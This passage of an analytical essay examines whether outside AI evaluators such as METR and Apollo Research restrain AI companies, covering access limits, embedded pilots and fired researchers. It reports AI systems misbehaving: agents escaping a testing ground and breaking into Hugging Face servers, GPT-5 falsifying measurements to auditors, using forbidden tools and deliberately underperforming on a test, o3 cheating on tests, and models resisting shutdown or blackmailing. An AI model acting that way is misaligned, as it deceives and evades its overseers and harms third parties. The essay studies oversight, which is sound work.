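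The causes also appeared at almost the same time. Forecasts shortened during 2022 and early 2023, MIRI's leaders had recently written about their despair, and politicians became interested after ChatGPT. In *One person's worth of mental energy for AI doom aversion jobs*, Lorec recalls looking for an alignment research partner three years earlier and not getting very far. Lorec adds that alignment research in general had not got far either, and that policy had meanwhile "become a thing". Even Lorec might not know whether either change alone would have been enough.

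Groups that close leave fewer accounts than groups that survive. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records only three closures: the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI's Superalignment team and the FTX Future Fund. It omits the Center for AI Policy, which also closed. Because of such gaps, the record could leave out theorists who changed fields because they needed a salary, and policy workers who gave up and went back to research.

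Separating the causes would require comparing people who moved with similar people who stayed, using views they had recorded beforehand. Grantmakers could start with alignment researchers whose applications they narrowly approved or rejected in 2022. The two groups should have had similar timelines and hopes for their research. If the rejected applicants were much more likely to move into evaluations or policy, donors' decisions were probably the cause. Among the approved applicants, one could then check whether those who moved were more likely than those who stayed to have shortened their timelines, lost hope in their research or received an offer from a government or company.

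## The dispute over whether outside evaluation restrains AI companies

People took up evaluation work for different reasons, but most of them hoped it would make AI companies behave more safely. An adviser to ControlAI argues that the work does harm, that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute should get no more money or attention for it, and that perhaps it should stop altogether. Several readers replied, and most thought the adviser had overstated the case, though some agreed that relations between evaluators and companies look unhealthy.

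### Tests without a law behind them

In November 2023, Apollo Research published a framework for how auditing AI models could reduce risk. Two of its assumptions were that regulations require independent audits and require action after worrying results. The adviser objects that no such regulation exists. A company can read an outsider's report and release the model anyway, and the adviser knew of no company that had blocked, postponed or restricted a model because of one. The adviser also thinks evaluators take up people and money that could have helped pass a law.

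One reader replied by listing laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and statutes in Texas and South Korea, and added that evaluators had often helped get such rules passed. The reader showed that regulation exists but didn't rebut the adviser's main point, because neither the EU's Code of Practice nor SB 53 requires a company to accept an outside tester's verdict.

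Other readers replied, more convincingly, that legislators cannot easily require a test that nobody knows how to run. They could create an agency with broad powers and let it work out the details, but that takes more political support, and the agency might achieve little. If capable evaluators already exist, a law only has to make voluntary cooperation compulsory. California's legislators did worry about a shortage of auditors, but they dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 instead of delaying them, so the shortage was probably not the only obstacle.

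Whether evaluations crowd out campaigning depends on what the evaluators and their donors would have done instead. Beth Barnes and Thomas Kwa both came to METR from technical work, and neither seems likely to have become a lobbyist. Donors can switch more easily. One reader thought donors should have funded groups like Palisade, which has reported on AI models resisting shutdown, instead of METR and Apollo. The adviser says that ControlAI now tends to cite Palisade's results, or Anthropic's on blackmail, and rarely cites the evaluators' own.

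METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was more useful to campaigners. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

### Who has to prove what

The adviser also thinks that evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Because experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause extinction and how anyone could make it safe, the adviser wants companies to prove, before they continue, that their research will not kill everyone. Evaluators work under the opposite rule, which lets a company carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Their tests also cannot show that a model is safe. The UK institute states that its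 evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to call any system safe.

A reader replied that evaluators did not create this rule. If no law covers a product, a company may sell it, and people who object have to persuade legislators. American companies could once sell almost anything as medicine. In 1962, after earlier rules and a public outcry over one disaster, Congress made manufacturers prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The reader sees evaluations as groundwork for a similar system, and sympathises with the idea of a pause but doubts that governments will agree to one. The comparison is encouraging about the eventual outcome, but drug law took decades to develop, and many people in AI safety think they have a few years at most.

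Another reader worried that someone who hardly follows AI may hear that a model cannot yet cause a certain catastrophe, relax, and later wish that somebody had pushed them to take the subject seriously. Something like this could have happened in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that on 9 July Apollo found no evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. The same month, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Apollo had compared models, not certified any as safe, but a busy official could easily miss the difference.

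Apollo Research has since changed what it wants to test. In an October 2026 post, it lists four claims about scheming that every safety case must make. A safety case is a company's own argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough. If the company has to make the argument and the evaluator only checks it, more of the burden of proof falls on the company, as the adviser wants. But requiring a safety case would restrain a company only if it had to stop when the argument failed.

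### Access, staff and friends

The adviser's remaining objection is that evaluators are not independent. Companies decide whether an evaluator gets access, when, and what it must keep secret. Barnes herself told 80,000 Hours in an interview that she would not call METR's work up to then meaningful oversight. Much of it was done under confidentiality agreements, and METR had no formal authority to alert anyone if it found something worrying.

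Unnamed insiders told the adviser that they would lose access if they publicly opposed the companies. The adviser searched the evaluators' websites for "extinction" and found two results for METR, one for Apollo and none for the UK institute. The adviser thinks outsiders take this silence as a sign that the situation is not urgent.

Evaluators spoke out more in 2026. In September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. In November, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was still working with Anthropic and OpenAI afterwards, so public criticism does not automatically end access. However, METR may be unusually safe from losing access because the companies badly needed a credible outsider after the Hugging Face attack. A less well-known group might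 have to be more careful about criticizing them publicly.

Staff ties are easier to document. Barnes had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools. Open Philanthropy, which had also funded OpenAI, provided part of Apollo's early money. A reader answered that financial regulators also hire from banks, because few other people understand finance, and that critics should judge evaluators by their work rather than their connections. The adviser replied that companies hide much of what they do, so outsiders have to use weaker evidence such as friendships and former jobs.

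It is reasonable to look harder at an evaluator's findings because of this evidence, but it cannot show that any finding is wrong. One reader made the more practical suggestion that the field needs at least some competent evaluators from outside its social circle.

METR also has political critics, who object to its ties to effective altruism and to the companies it would be checking. Curi reported in September 2026 that an Anthropic employee had just left to join METR. METR answers that it takes no company money and that Christiano joined OpenAI's foundation board only after the Hugging Face investigation his wife helped lead. This addresses payment and the order of events, but not the suspicion that people who share friends and beliefs will look for the same problems and miss the same ones.

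A critic of effective altruism is likely to suspect METR of exaggerating the danger of AI, while the ControlAI adviser suspects evaluators of understating it. Both could be right if evaluators overstate the risk from AI in general but are lenient with particular companies. However, in the autumn of 2026 METR found fault with OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents as well as with Anthropic's risk report, so it was not lenient with either company.

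The proposed replacements also have conflicts of interest. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, but a competitor has commercial reasons to find fault. Contractors such as Booz Allen sell other services to companies and governments. Curi quotes Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, as saying that the companies' transparency depends on their goodwill and that this is not enough. His objection would apply to any evaluator a company can turn away.

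### Working inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concedes that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally. These risks also depend on whether the company monitors the model and how it responds to worrying behaviour, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo therefore asks for the access an employee would have.

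On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The most detailed accounts of the terms are Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the extracts from OpenAI and Apollo in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

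| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints and data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
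| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety case documents |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and a longer assessment is planned for early 2027. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace, and approves the staff. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

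Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other confidential information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because risks that arise before release are the main reason to put evaluators inside a company. The public will not see the full findings, but they will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the executives will see them.

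Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewards and another on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will know that something is missing but not whether it matters.

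METR worked under comparable terms for an earlier report on several companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluator needs to protect its own privacy as well as the company's, and explores using cryptography and special hardware to do both. A company that saw an evaluator's questions in advance could train a model to answer them. Embedding evaluators in the company's office, where they work on its devices, may solve the problem of access, but it makes their questions harder to hide.

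OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible when a report would show people how to get around a safeguard, but it means the public may hear about a problem only once the company can say it has dealt with it.

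### Objections to the pilots

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said employees matter because they point out what an investigator has missed. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

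OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This may be true, but it is not what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

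Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to accept them, but should also insist that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He considers Goodfire's role the least like an evaluation because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which looks to him like contract work, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

By 4 December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo had negotiated the right to describe such limits and used it less than three weeks after announcing the pilot. This is some evidence of Apollo's independence,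 but it also shows how much OpenAI controls.

### The fired researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (1 October 2026), Sinkewicz relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI and the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, have confirmed the dismissals but disagree about the reason.

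In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

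The link to METR therefore rests mainly on Korbak's account and concerns only him. OpenAI has not said publicly what information he shared or why sharing it broke the rules, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissal was fair. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact and warn that their former colleagues are now afraid to work with outsiders in ways that used to be normal. The dismissals could have this effect even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who are unsure what the rules allow will probably avoid some work with outsiders that is permitted.

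### What companies did with the findings

The early record mostly supports the adviser. According to the *GPT-4o system card*, METR and Apollo assessed that model after OpenAI had released its text version. In 2025, METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR noticed o3 tended to cheat on tests and warned that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety and released both models.

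For GPT-5, OpenAI commissioned a broader set of outside tests, including tests of hacking, laboratory planning and deception. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements to hide a regulatory breach, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on a test to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, and OpenAI released it. Such findings may well have shaped later training, since Apollo and OpenAI also worked together on reducing scheming, but they did not visibly delay a release.

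The record since the summer of 2026 is more favourable to the evaluators. In October, METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models. This is the best example of a company changing its conduct in an area an outsider had criticised. OpenAI also had its own reasons to improve monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so METR's report may have influenced which problems OpenAI fixed more than its decision to act.

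METR published its detailed report on that attack in late August, about two weeks before Altman promised outsiders employee-like access. The attack probably did more than the report to prompt that promise. Still, without METR's investigation, the public would have had to rely much more on OpenAI's own account.

The effect of METR's November assessment of Anthropic is harder to judge. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. But it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In early December, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and would wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. Amodei had already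 called for a slowdown in September, so Anthropic might have taken these steps without METR's assessment.

Anthropic's redactions also prevent legislators and rival experts from checking how METR reached its estimate in the assessment. The company said that publishing the redacted evidence could speed up its competitors, which is a plausible worry about research methods.

No company in these cases publicly held back a model because of an outside evaluator's finding. The clearest stops had other causes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company suspended access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures in internal use that its pre-release tests had missed. Anthropic took two of its best models offline in June because the Commerce Department made it do so.

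The absence of a public case is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because if an evaluator privately reports a problem and the company fixes it before release, outsiders see only an ordinary release. Confidentiality could be hiding such successes, or equally, warnings that companies ignored.

### Evidence that could settle it

Companies could resolve much of this dispute by publishing a dated log of each serious outside finding, their plans beforehand and their response. If they repeatedly made difficult changes to their plans after receiving such findings, the adviser would be wrong that evaluations have no force without a law. If they made only easy fixes, the adviser would be mostly right. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have Transluce's unredacted findings, so it could at least say whether the public version represents them fairly.

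Another useful test would come if an outside evaluator considered a model too dangerous, the company disagreed, and the European Commission had to decide whether to act. If the Commission intervened, evaluations would have the legal force that Apollo assumed in 2023. If it always accepted the company's judgement, more testing would do little to restrain companies in Europe.

Testing the claim that evaluations draw resources away from campaigning requires different evidence. Researchers would need to learn from donors what they would have funded instead, and from evaluators what other jobs they had considered.

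Evidence may come sooner on whether evaluators can criticise the companies without losing access. Apollo has already complained about its pilot, and Transluce's first report is due before OpenAI settles the terms of the larger assessment planned for early 2027. If both groups publish unfavourable findings and then get broader access, the fear of losing access will look exaggerated. If OpenAI replaces them with more agreeable evaluators, the adviser's objection about independence will be much harder to answer.
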